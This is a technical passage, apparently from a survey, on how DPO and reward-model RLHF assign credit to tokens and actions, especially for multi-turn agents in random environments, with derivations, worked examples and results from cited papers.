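| Supervised fine-tuning only | 63.1 | 27.6 |
| DPO applied directly to the policy | 68.2 | 29.8 |
| PPO, one score per response | 66.3 | 27.2 |
| PPO, DPO's token rewards | 68.7 | 27.4 |
| PPO, Q-RM's token scores | 72.2 | 33.0 |
| REINFORCE, one score per response | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE, DPO's token rewards | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| REINFORCE, Q-RM's token scores | 72.1 | 34.5 |

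DPO's token rewards helped somewhat on GSM8K. On the harder MATH benchmark, they made almost no difference with PPO and did worse than a single score per answer with REINFORCE. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, DPO's scores ranked complete answers more accurately than Q-RM's, but policies trained on DPO's scores solved fewer problems. One would expect this if DPO learns the total reward for an answer accurately but distributes it poorly among the tokens. The results also suggest that a separate model such as Q-RM can learn better token credit from the same kind of label, although Q-RM's designers ran the comparison themselves.

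Yuan and colleagues had better results with units larger than a token. They trained scorers on 33,000 maths instructions, with eight solutions for each, and summed the log-ratios within each step of a solution. Selecting the solution whose weakest step scored highest worked better than their versions of two methods that train on automatically generated step labels. Summing the token scores within a step may average out some of their noise. The same models did not generally become better at writing solutions.

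The difference between scoring and writing is even larger in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model could not generate a single correct cycle. A correct answer can become a thousand times more likely than it was under the reference policy and still be too rare to appear.

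In the same work, the team tested whether credit goes to the meaning of a response or to its wording. They trained models on four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then paraphrased all eight. Separate reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would get 50% right, so training had often lowered the reward of the paraphrased agreement relative to the paraphrased disagreement.

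The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of its synonyms. The test exaggerates this problem because it uses so few training responses. When the subject changed, for example from general chat to maths or code, implicit rewards did as well as separate reward models or better.

Some of the noise may disappear as training continues. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked token rewards throughout a standard DPO run. The tokens with the largest rewards early in training were often not the ones with the largest rewards at the end, and the ranking settled only gradually. Scores were least stable where the reference policy's next-token predictions were most uncertain, with a correlation of 0.86 between that uncertainty and the variance of the scores over the second half of training. The odd rewards for line breaks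 could therefore partly depend on when in training they are measured, although the ranking could still be wrong after it settles.

Zhao and colleagues then used the token rewards during training, giving more weight to tokens with large and reliable rewards and updating these token weights as the model changed. They acknowledge that the normalising terms in their derivation no longer cancel, so the new loss is an approximation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preferences from one of two automatic labellers, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%, but only to 41.2% when the token weights were fixed. On MT-Bench, which tests conversations with a follow-up question, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

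## What fails when the environment responds between the model's actions?

A language model writes every word of a summary, but when an agent talks to a user, runs a program or opens web pages, the environment supplies part of the text. Developers can still apply the DPO loss to such trajectories, and its derivation holds if the agent's actions fully determine the environment's replies. If the replies involve chance, the policy that minimises the loss may be the wrong one, however much data there is, because training favours actions that happened to turn out well over actions that were good choices. A separate reward model avoids this error only if it scores what actually happened and training then averages those scores over the possible replies.

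### The luck of each step

After each action the environment returns an observation, and the next state is the previous state plus the action and the observation. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), a method for training assistants that call tools, the observations are the user's answers to the assistant's questions and the results of its tool calls.

One action can now lead to several states, so its value includes an average over them:

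$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The optimal policy still has the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(Q^*-V^*)/\beta}$ at each state, so the log-ratio of an action is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big] - V^*(s_t).$$

With deterministic transitions, the values cancel along the trajectory. Here the log-ratio contains the average value of the possible next states, while the following step starts from the value of the state that actually came up. The two differ by the luck of that step:

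$$\ell_t = V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

An agent that opens a usually reliable web page has slightly good luck if the page loads and much worse luck if it doesn't. Summing over the trajectory gives

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \ell_t.$$

Two trajectories from the same start share $V^*(s_0)$, which cancels in the comparison as before. The luck in how the environment responds can differ between them, so it doesn't cancel. Preferences based on total reward therefore depend on both the log-ratios and this luck, but the DPO loss includes only the log-ratios.

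Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive the same remainder for episodes whose reward comes at the end. They call it term (C) and show that, with a probability of at least 0.9,

$$|C| \le 4\Big[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big]^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the luck at step $t$, given what came before. Luck at one step is uncorrelated with luck at another, so the variances add up. Ten steps with a standard deviation of 0.5 each give a bound of 6.3, and forty such steps give twice that. These are large numbers on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a reward gap of 4 already means a 98% preference. The bound also leaves out the unluckiest trajectories, which may be the ones that matter most, and it doesn't say how far the trained policy will be from the best one.

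### A safe action and a gamble

The effects of luck don't cancel out over a large dataset, even though the luck at each step averages zero, because people's choices depend on rewards through the logistic function, which is nonlinear.

Suppose an agent has to choose between asking the user for confirmation and going ahead without it. Asking is safe and always returns 1. Going ahead is a gamble that returns 2 with probability 0.9, because it saves time, and -10 with probability 0.1, because it destroys something. The gamble's average return is 0.8. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, the correct policy gambles with probability

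$$\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8}+e^{1}} = 0.45.$$

The luck is $2-0.8 = 1.2$ after a successful gamble and $-10-0.8 = -10.8$ after a failed one.

Now suppose people compare trajectories by their results. They prefer a successful gamble to the safe action with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and a failed gamble with probability $\sigma(-11) = 0.00002$. Overall, they prefer the gamble in $0.9\times0.731 = 65.8\%$ of comparisons.

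Trajectory-level DPO gives both kinds of gamble the same implicit reward because the agent took the same action in both. It can at best fit the overall win rate, which puts the gamble's implicit reward 0.654 above the safe action's. The resulting policy gambles 65.8% of the time.

| Method | Learned advantage of the gamble | Probability of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reference policy | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
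| Correct policy | -0.2 | 0.450 | 0.910 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.868 |
| Reward model scoring the action only, then optimisation | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.868 |
| Reward model scoring the outcome, then averaging and optimisation | -0.2 | 0.450 | 0.910 |

DPO leaves this agent worse off than no training would. More comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the 65.8%. Lowering $\beta$ makes the error larger, because the policy then follows the learned preference more strongly. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's policy gambles 99.9% of the time, while the correct policy gambles 11.9% of the time.

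The size of a failed gamble's loss also has little effect on DPO. If failure returned -1,000 instead of -10, the gamble's average return would fall to -98.2. But people already reject almost every failed gamble, so the win rate would stay at 65.8% and the trained policy would not change.

Applying the one-step formula for the optimum to whole trajectories makes the mistake easier to see. Under the reference policy, the safe action has probability 0.5, a successful gamble 0.45 and a failed gamble 0.05. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r}$ and rescaling gives 29% safe actions, 71% successful gambles and about one failed gamble in two million trajectories. No agent can achieve this distribution, because the formula treats the environment's reply as the model's choice, when the model controls only whether it gambles.

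### What the separate reward model has to do

A reward model can take the outcome as an input and learn separate scores for the safe action, the successful gamble and the failed gamble. In the third stage of RLHF, the agent tries the gamble many times, the environment returns successes and failures in their true proportions, and the reward model scores each result. PPO then averages these scores to estimate how good the action was. Scoring the outcomes and averaging over them are both necessary. A reward model that scores only the action fits the same 65.8% as DPO, and later optimisation cannot recover the lost information.

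When the same gamble succeeds in one trajectory and fails in another, a reward model trained on the comparison learns how bad the failure is. The comparison has no effect on DPO training, because both trajectories contain the same action and their log-ratios cancel.

A separate reward model makes the correct answer possible to learn but doesn't guarantee it, because the size of a disaster is difficult to learn from preferences. In this example, the reward model must score a failed gamble below -8 (with the safe action at 1 and success at 2), or averaging will still favour gambling. With the true reward of -10, people would choose the failure over the safe action about once in 60,000 comparisons. A smaller dataset probably contains no such choice, so the fitted score would depend on when training stopped. Comparisons with moderately bad outcomes would help by placing the failure on the scale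 in smaller steps.

The same error can occur in a one-step task. Suppose a person asks a model for an investment tip, and labellers compare two tips after seeing how the investments performed. The model writes only one response, but if the labels depend on chance outcomes and the implicit reward depends only on the words, DPO will favour tips that usually do slightly better but occasionally lose everything. The equivalence fails because the labels reflect luck, which has more opportunities to affect them in long episodes with an unpredictable environment.

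### How much damage luck does

Small, symmetrical luck does little harm. If the gamble returned 1.3 or 0.3 with equal probability, its average would still be 0.8 and it would win 45.3% of comparisons with the safe action, so DPO's policy would gamble 45.3% of the time instead of 45.0%. Replies can also vary without introducing any luck. If a user might word an answer in many ways that all leave the agent equally well placed, $\ell_t$ is zero.

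Many agent tasks have only two results, success and failure. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), for example, scores each episode 0 or 1 by testing the final state of the environment. With one decision and two possible results, luck distorts the strength of the preference but does not reverse it. A reversal like the one in the main example requires more than two possible scores. Suppose the safe action succeeds 90% of the time and the gamble 80%. When one action succeeds and the other fails, the gamble wins 30.8% of the time. DPO correctly learns to prefer the safe action, but too strongly, since the correct policy at $\beta = 1$ would gamble 47.5% of the time.

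The way developers choose pairs can make this problem worse. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on agents that research questions online, generates several trajectories per task and pairs the two that score highest with the two that score lowest. This makes the labels clearer, but it also favours lucky trajectories if the scores depend on chance. If one samples eight trajectories from the reference policy in the original gamble and always labels the best as preferred to the worst, the best is nearly always a successful gamble. The gamble is preferred in 99.3% of the resulting pairs in which the actions differ, and at $\beta = 1$ DPO's policy would gamble just as often.

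The criteria for judging attempts also matter. OffSeeker's evaluator, a language model, scores logical consistency and factual correctness as well as overall quality, so a sensible search that finds nothing can score better than a careless one. If labellers went further and judged each decision only by the odds at the time, they would prefer the gamble with probability $\sigma(0.8-1) = 0.45$ whether or not it succeeded, and DPO would learn the correct policy.

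According to Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Hejna and colleagues extended DPO in 2023 by assuming that people judge trajectories by the advantages of their actions. This is the regret preference model, which no longer agrees with a comparison of total rewards when outcomes depend partly on chance. The assumption removes the luck term, but it requires labellers to know how likely each outcome was. A program that checks only the final result can't provide such labels.

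### Replies that the agent's actions determine

The luck term vanishes when the same actions from the same start always produce the same replies. Xiong and colleagues study a setting where this is usually true. A model solves a maths problem by writing Python code, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output before continuing. When the code fixes the output, there is only one possible next state and $C = 0$, even if the model can't predict that output.

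Even code execution is not always deterministic. Code that draws random numbers without a fixed seed, depends on the current time or fetches a live web page can produce different outputs on different runs. Conversations with people are less deterministic still, since the same question can get many answers.

For the deterministic case, Xiong and colleagues derive a multi-turn loss, M-DPO. For one pair of trajectories it is

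$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right).$$

Putting the probability of the whole trajectory into the ordinary DPO loss gives the same formula more quickly. The environment's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference policy, so they cancel in each ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the actions. This cancellation happens in every environment, but the luck term vanishes only in deterministic ones. The shorter derivation therefore gives the same loss in every environment, even though that loss has the right optimum only when $C = 0$, which is why Xiong and colleagues work through the full derivation. The loss is still in use. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) trains a tool-using agent with a trajectory-level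 DPO loss that splits the probability of a trajectory over its actions in the same way.

### Keeping the environment's words out of the loss

Running ordinary DPO on the entire log of a multi-turn episode treats the interpreter's output, such as a Python error message, as though the model had generated it. This is easy to do because the log looks like one long text, and a language model can assign a probability to any text.

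The environment's true probabilities cancel in the ratio between the policy and the reference policy, but the model's predicted probabilities for the environment's text don't, because training changes them. Suppose a losing trajectory contains an error message of 200 tokens. Training can lower the policy's log-probability for each token by 0.05, which lowers the trajectory's log-ratio by 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between winner and loser grows by 1, and the loss on a previously untouched pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the model has only become worse at predicting error messages and its own actions haven't changed.

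The solution is to mask those tokens by leaving their log-probabilities out of the sum. They stay in the context because the model needs the output to choose its next action. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* states that observation tokens "enter the context but receive no probability". Xiong and colleagues implemented the mask by giving every token from the prompt or the interpreter a label that the training software ignores.

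Masking is also necessary in random environments, but it doesn't remove the luck term. In the gamble, the environment's reply could be the single word "success" or "failure". Masking that word stops the policy from learning to predict it, but DPO still gambles 65.8% of the time.

### The multi-turn experiments of 2024

Xiong and colleagues tested M-DPO on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. They first fine-tuned four models on 510,000 solutions that used Python. They then trained the models on preferences in three rounds, each with a fresh third of 60,000 problems. In each round, the current model attempted every problem 20 times and the previous version 10 times, with up to six turns per attempt. The team marked attempts as correct or incorrect by their final answers, then randomly paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. They discarded correct attempts whose last piece of code had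 failed, because the models sometimes produced a memorised answer regardless of their own working. The newest model became the reference policy for the next round.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with GSM8K first and MATH second. "Imitation" means further fine-tuning on correct attempts only. "Unmasked DPO" used the same kind of repeated training but included the interpreter's output in the loss.

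| Model | Supervised | Imitation | Unmasked DPO | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

M-DPO beat unmasked DPO in all eight comparisons, but only by 1.1 to 2.5 points. On Gemma-1.1-7B, the 2.2-point gap on GSM8K amounts to 29 of the 1,319 test problems. A multi-turn version of KTO also beat its unmasked counterpart in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The team describes one case in which badly written code triggered a long, strange error message, and argues that learning to predict such messages harms the model's reasoning.

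Changing other parts of the recipe on Gemma-1.1-7B had effects at least as large. The standard recipe used $\beta = 0.1$, three passes over the supervised data and 30 attempts per problem.

| Change to the recipe | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Original reference policy kept throughout | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| All attempts from the current model | 83.1 | 49.5 |
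| 12 attempts per problem | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 6 attempts per problem | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| One pass over the supervised data | 80.6 | 46.7 |
| Extra imitation loss on the preferred attempt | 81.7 | 49.5 |

Keeping the original reference policy, instead of replacing it after every round, lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH, a larger drop than leaving out the mask caused. The better results therefore came from a version that departs from the derivation, which assumes a fixed reference policy. Replacing the reference lets the model keep moving away from its starting point as long as this raises the reward. Xiong and colleagues say that this in effect maximises the reward without a KL penalty. They suspect that it works for maths because checking an answer gives a more accurate reward than judging a chat response, and because variety matters less when few lines of reasoning are correct.

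Variety still mattered for collecting data. With $\beta = 0.01$, the model improved most in the first round but then produced attempts that were too similar, so it learned less from later rounds. Mixing in attempts from the previous version helped by adding variety. More attempts per problem mainly raised the chance of getting at least one correct attempt at a hard problem. Six attempts covered 60% of the problems, 12 covered 83% and 30 covered 92.5%.

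The extra imitation loss hurt a well-trained starting model but helped a poorly trained one. The poorly trained model, which had only 100 steps of supervised training, solved 50.8% of GSM8K. One round of M-DPO raised this to 57.8%, and adding the imitation loss raised it to 61.0%. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ destroyed the model's reasoning within a few steps, while rates between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $4 \times 10^{-7}$ worked.

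Preference training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. When the models had more than 16 attempts per problem and any successful attempt counted as solving it, the trained and untrained models did about equally well.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since they date from 2024 and come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the results are still good evidence for masking. They can't show what happens when the environment's responses involve chance, because the team chose a task with almost no randomness. The team also didn't run PPO on the same problems, so the results don't show whether M-DPO matches reinforcement learning even in a deterministic environment.

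### Putting the luck back into the loss

For random environments, Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the luck of each trajectory and adding it to the implicit reward. If $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two trajectories and $C_w$ and $C_l$ their total luck, the corrected loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w + C_w - \hat r_l - C_l\big).$$

With this correction, the correct policy minimises the loss for the gamble. Under that policy, the gamble's implicit reward is 0.2 below the safe action's. The corrected gap is $-0.2+1.2 = 1$ after a success and $-0.2-10.8 = -11$ after a failure, and both match the true differences in reward.

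But calculating the luck requires the value of each outcome and the probability of reaching it. Xiong and colleagues propose training a value network with the soft Bellman equation and estimating the averages by sampling. This requires sampling several replies to the same action, which is easy with a simulator and hard with a real customer. It also brings back the value network, one of the components that DPO was designed to do without, and training that network requires a source of rewards. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the line between direct preference learning and conventional reinforcement learning less clear, and they leave the corrected algorithm to future work.

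The paper gives a guarantee for random environments whose workings are unknown at the start. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, the average shortfall per round, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. This guarantee applies to a different algorithm from the one tested on maths problems. The algorithm in the theorem fits a separate reward model to the preferences and a second model to the environment's transitions, then calculates a policy from the two.

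### Other extensions to general decision processes

Nika and colleagues take a different route to a multi-step version of DPO. They work with occupancy measures. The occupancy of a state and action is the share of its time that a policy spends taking that action in that state, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. Writing $d(s,a)$ for the occupancy under the trained policy and $d_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$ for the reference, they penalise the divergence between the two occupancies instead of the divergence between the policies. The optimal occupancy $d^*$ then satisfies

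$$\beta\log\frac{d^*(s_t,a_t)}{d_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\alpha(s_{t+1}) - \alpha(s_t) - \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ plays the part of the value function. Multiplying the equation for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and adding up the steps cancels every $\alpha$ except the one for the starting state, which both trajectories share. The constant $\beta$ also cancels between two trajectories. This gives a DPO loss for tasks with discounting.

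The cancellation again works only if $\alpha(s_{t+1})$ is a single number. If the next state were random, the equation would contain an average over the possible next states, and the luck term would reappear in discounted form. Nika and colleagues restrict their result to deterministic transitions and leave more general versions open.

Their loss also has practical problems. The time the reference policy spends in each state is often hard to calculate, so they suggest treating the resulting term as a setting to tune. The learned occupancies must be consistent with one another, since an agent can't leave a state more often than it arrives there.

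Even when the environment's responses involve no chance, a separate reward model has an advantage on longer tasks in their analysis. They assume that the reward is linear in $d_R$ features, that the logarithm of the occupancy is linear in $d_M$ features up to a normalising constant, and that training finds the exact optimum. With $n$ comparisons, the error from RLHF's learning stage is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. DPO's error is of order $d_M/(\beta n)$, which becomes comparable to $\sqrt{d_M/n}$ at the best choice of $\beta$. If 10 features describe the reward and 1,000 describe the policy's behaviour, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons for the same error, leaving aside constants and how well the data covers the features. The two feature counts may be close in a one-step task, but over many steps the policy typically needs more features than the reward.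 These figures depend heavily on the linear assumptions.

Changing the weight of each step does not account for randomness in the environment's responses. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which trains agents to use a command line, criticises standard DPO for ignoring the changing state of the environment and instead uses DMPO, a loss with discounted weights. But *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), which introduced DMPO, defines a transition as a function with a single next state, so its setting is deterministic too. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) starts with random transitions but then considers only language models writing one token at a time, where transitions are not random.

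### Methods for random environments

Papers that treat the environment's transitions as random also tend to keep a reward model. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a fixed set of compared trajectories, fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, and relates rewards to values through the Bellman equation. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes random transitions and uses comparisons of trajectories, but presents DPO only in its usual form, which compares two continuations of the same prompt.

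Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, model the rewards and the environment separately. Their method, PSPL, keeps one probability distribution over possible reward functions and another over possible transition probabilities. It starts from a fixed set of compared trajectories. In each episode, it draws two guesses from the distributions, each covering both the rewards and the environment, then calculates the best policy for each guess and runs both policies. A rater says which trajectory was better, and the method updates the distributions. At the end, it calculates a policy from the most probable reward function and transition probabilities.

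For the gamble, PSPL would count how often the gamble succeeded, learn from comparisons how bad a failure was, and then average the two possible returns. Trajectory-level DPO doesn't do this calculation. PSPL still has an explicit reward model and adds a model of the environment, although Agnihotri and colleagues present learning from preferences as a way around the weaknesses of learned reward models in RLHF.

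In the reported experiments, PSPL does better than DPO and IPO in two benchmark environments. But the methods differ in their data as well as in how they handle chance. PSPL collects new comparisons as it learns, while DPO and IPO train on a fixed dataset, so PSPL's advantage could come from better data, from averaging over outcomes, or both. A cleaner test would give DPO and an outcome-scoring reward model the same trajectories and labels, then vary how random the environment is. PSPL's analysis also assumes a finite set of states, and its environment model keeps a separate set of probabilities for every state and action. A language agent's state is the entire text so far, which rarely repeats, so applying the idea to such agents would require a neural network to predict the environment's replies or their value.

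## What can a preference between two long episodes teach about each step?

A preference between two long episodes is a single label for dozens of actions. Trajectory-level DPO applies that label equally to every action, so good actions in the losing episode become less likely along with the mistake that lost it. Many comparisons can correct this, because good actions also appear in winning episodes, but only if similar decisions recur often enough. Several methods therefore compare shorter stretches of an episode, though the shorter the stretch, the more its label has to reflect what would have happened afterwards.

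### One label for forty actions

Suppose an agent has to buy a waterproof jacket in size M from an online shop, and it makes two attempts of twenty steps each. In both, it searches sensibly, reads product pages and checks prices. At step 12 of the second attempt, it selects size L instead of M, then completes the payment correctly. The shop responds deterministically, so the outcome depends only on the agent's actions. The only label is that the first attempt was better.

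Write $\delta_t$ for the log-ratio of the action at step $t$:

$$\delta_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Most of the losses in this section have the form $-\log\sigma(S_w - S_l)$ and differ mainly in how they calculate the score $S$ of each side. For trajectory-level DPO, $S = \beta\sum_t\delta_t$. Every term in the sum has the same weight, so an update pushes equally to raise the probability of each of the twenty winning actions and to lower the probability of each of the twenty losing actions.

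If the forty log-probabilities respond equally to these pushes, and training stops at a gap of 2 with $\beta = 1$, each action in the winning episode ends with a log-ratio of 0.05 and each action in the losing episode with -0.05. Selecting size L has become about 5% less likely, and so has each of the nineteen sensible actions in the same episode.

If the two attempts had been identical up to step 12, the first eleven actions would have appeared in both sums and cancelled. The remaining eighteen actions would then share the gap, at 0.11 each. The mistake would get slightly more of the blame, but paying correctly would get just as much.

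### How repeated comparisons separate the steps

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each of its 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins the purchase. About 36% of attempts succeed. On average, a failed attempt contains 1.6 mistakes, so more than 18 of its 20 actions are good.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each matching a successful episode with a failed one. The right choice at step 12 appears in all 1,000 winners and about 922 losers, while the wrong choice appears in no winners and about 78 losers. At the start of training, all pairs have equal weight, so the right choice gets about 78 more pushes up than down, and the wrong choice gets about 78 pushes down. The average update over many pairs therefore favours the right choice, even though most of the downward pushes fall on good actions.

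*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes when comparisons between episodes cannot separate the contributions of individual steps. It treats learning as a logistic regression whose unknowns are the policy's log-probabilities, one for each combination of state and action. Each comparison gives one row of a matrix, with positive entries for the preferred episode's actions, negative entries for the other episode's and zeros elsewhere. Any change to the log-probabilities that leaves every row's total unchanged also leaves the loss unchanged. With fewer comparisons than unknowns, many policies usually fit the data equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the data.

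A language agent has far more unknowns than comparisons, because its state is the entire history. Two options at each of twenty steps give 1,048,575 decision points, and the agent will rarely visit the same one twice. For example, choosing a size after one search is formally a separate decision from choosing a size after another. The counting argument above works only if the network treats such decisions as similar.

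### What a value function or a step reward could add

In the same example, the chance of success is 36% at the start and 63% just before step 12, after eleven good steps. Choosing size M at step 12 raises it to 66%. Choosing size L drops it to zero, where it stays. An algorithm that scores each action by the change in this chance would penalise choosing L by 0.63 and give the eight later steps no penalty.

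PPO's value network supplies estimates of this kind. It learns them from the same final results, so it also has little information to learn from, but it can combine the results of many episodes that pass through similar states. If its estimates are poor, the drop appears at the wrong step.

A reward for each step would locate the mistake more directly, but *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most agent environments do not provide one. It suggests asking GPT-4 to find the bad action. Reinforcement learning does not automatically provide step rewards either. GRPO, which has no value network, assigns the same final reward to every action in an attempt, a weakness that *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* also criticises.

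### Comparing whole episodes

Song and colleagues introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which applies the DPO loss to entire episodes. They first train an agent to imitate expert episodes. The agent then attempts each training task once, and they pair its attempt with the expert's, preferring the one with the higher reward and discarding ties. After training on these pairs, the agent can generate another set of failures.

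The score is the plain sum $\beta\sum_t\delta_t$. Song and colleagues derive it by treating the whole episode as one response to the task instruction, so the partition function depends only on the instruction and cancels. As the previous section showed, this gives the right optimum if the environment is deterministic. They acknowledge that the method in effect treats the failed attempt as wrong from its first action, even though the mistake may come in the middle.

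ETO was tested with Llama-2-7B-Chat in three simulated environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the reward depends on how well a purchase matches the request. ScienceWorld consists of school science experiments with credit for subgoals, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks with a reward of 0 or 1. Expert episodes average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld. The table gives the average reward as a percentage, using unfamiliar tasks for ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.

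| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, then ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Coarse labels were therefore enough for a useful improvement. PPO's collapse on ALFWorld is weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because PPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

The expert's episodes probably account for much of ETO's success. When the winning episode is an expert's, making all of its actions more likely does little harm. Song and colleagues also tried skipping the imitation stage and pairing only the untrained model's own attempts on WebShop, and its average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning on its successful attempts instead raised the reward to 48.4, and ETO then raised it to 51.2. When ETO was repeated, WebShop and ScienceWorld scores improved for two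 rounds and then declined, while ALFWorld scores improved only in the first round.

### Does the partition function cancel over several turns?

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* presents DMPO as a correction to ETO. It argues that the partition functions $Z(s)$ of two episodes can't cancel, because they depend on the current state and the episodes pass through different states after the first step.

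This would be correct if the one-step formula, with the immediate reward in the exponent, held at every step. But over several steps, the exponent contains $Q^*$ instead. If transitions are deterministic, the state-dependent terms then cancel, as in the token-level derivation. DMPO's setting has deterministic transitions, so the obstacle doesn't arise there.

DMPO also discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The values still cancel if the log-ratios are discounted in the same way. If the KL penalty is discounted too, the optimal policy's log-ratios $\delta_t^*$ satisfy

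$$\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\delta_t^* = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0).$$

Only the value of the shared starting state remains, and it cancels between the two episodes.

Unequal episode lengths do not cause a problem either. Suppose an agent can stop at once for a reward of 1 or continue to a second choice between rewards of 2 and 0. The reference policy picks each option half the time, $\beta = 1$, and there is no discounting. The values are the same as in the earlier two-token example. Stopping has a log-ratio of -0.240, and continuing to the reward of 2 has log-ratios of 0.194 and 0.566. The episodes' total log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as their rewards do, although one episode has one step and the other has two.

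### What DMPO does instead

Like the method of Nika and colleagues, DMPO penalises changes in the occupancy measure $d^\pi$ instead of changes in the policy. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The argument for this penalty comes from research on imitation. An agent that has learned only which action to take in each familiar state may behave almost at random once an error takes it to an unfamiliar one. A penalty on occupancy favours actions that lead back to familiar states.

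If we ignore any constraints on which occupancies are possible, the solution is $d^* = d_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the same for all states. The reward of a step is then $\beta\log(d^*/d_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. The constant $\beta\log Z$ appears once per step, so it cancels only if the two episodes are equally long. If one episode has 20 steps and the other has 10, with no discounting, $10\,\beta\log Z$ remains. DMPO divides each episode's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors, so each episode contributes one $\beta\log Z$ and the two cancel.

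The occupancy of a step includes the probabilities of all the actions that led to it. Collecting the terms for each action gives the DMPO score

$$S = \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\,\delta_t, \qquad \phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The first action always has a weight of 1, and later actions have less. In the jacket example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the wrong choice at step 12 has a weight of 0.22 and the last action has 0.015. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first action counts. DMPO sets these weights by position alone, so early actions get more weight whether or not they had more effect on the outcome.

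The length normalisation also changes the assumption about how people choose between episodes. Without discounting, an episode that earns 1 after twenty steps averages 0.05 per step, while one that earns 0.5 after five steps averages 0.10. Under DMPO's model, people usually prefer the second. In its experiments, however, expert episodes are the winners regardless of their average reward per step.

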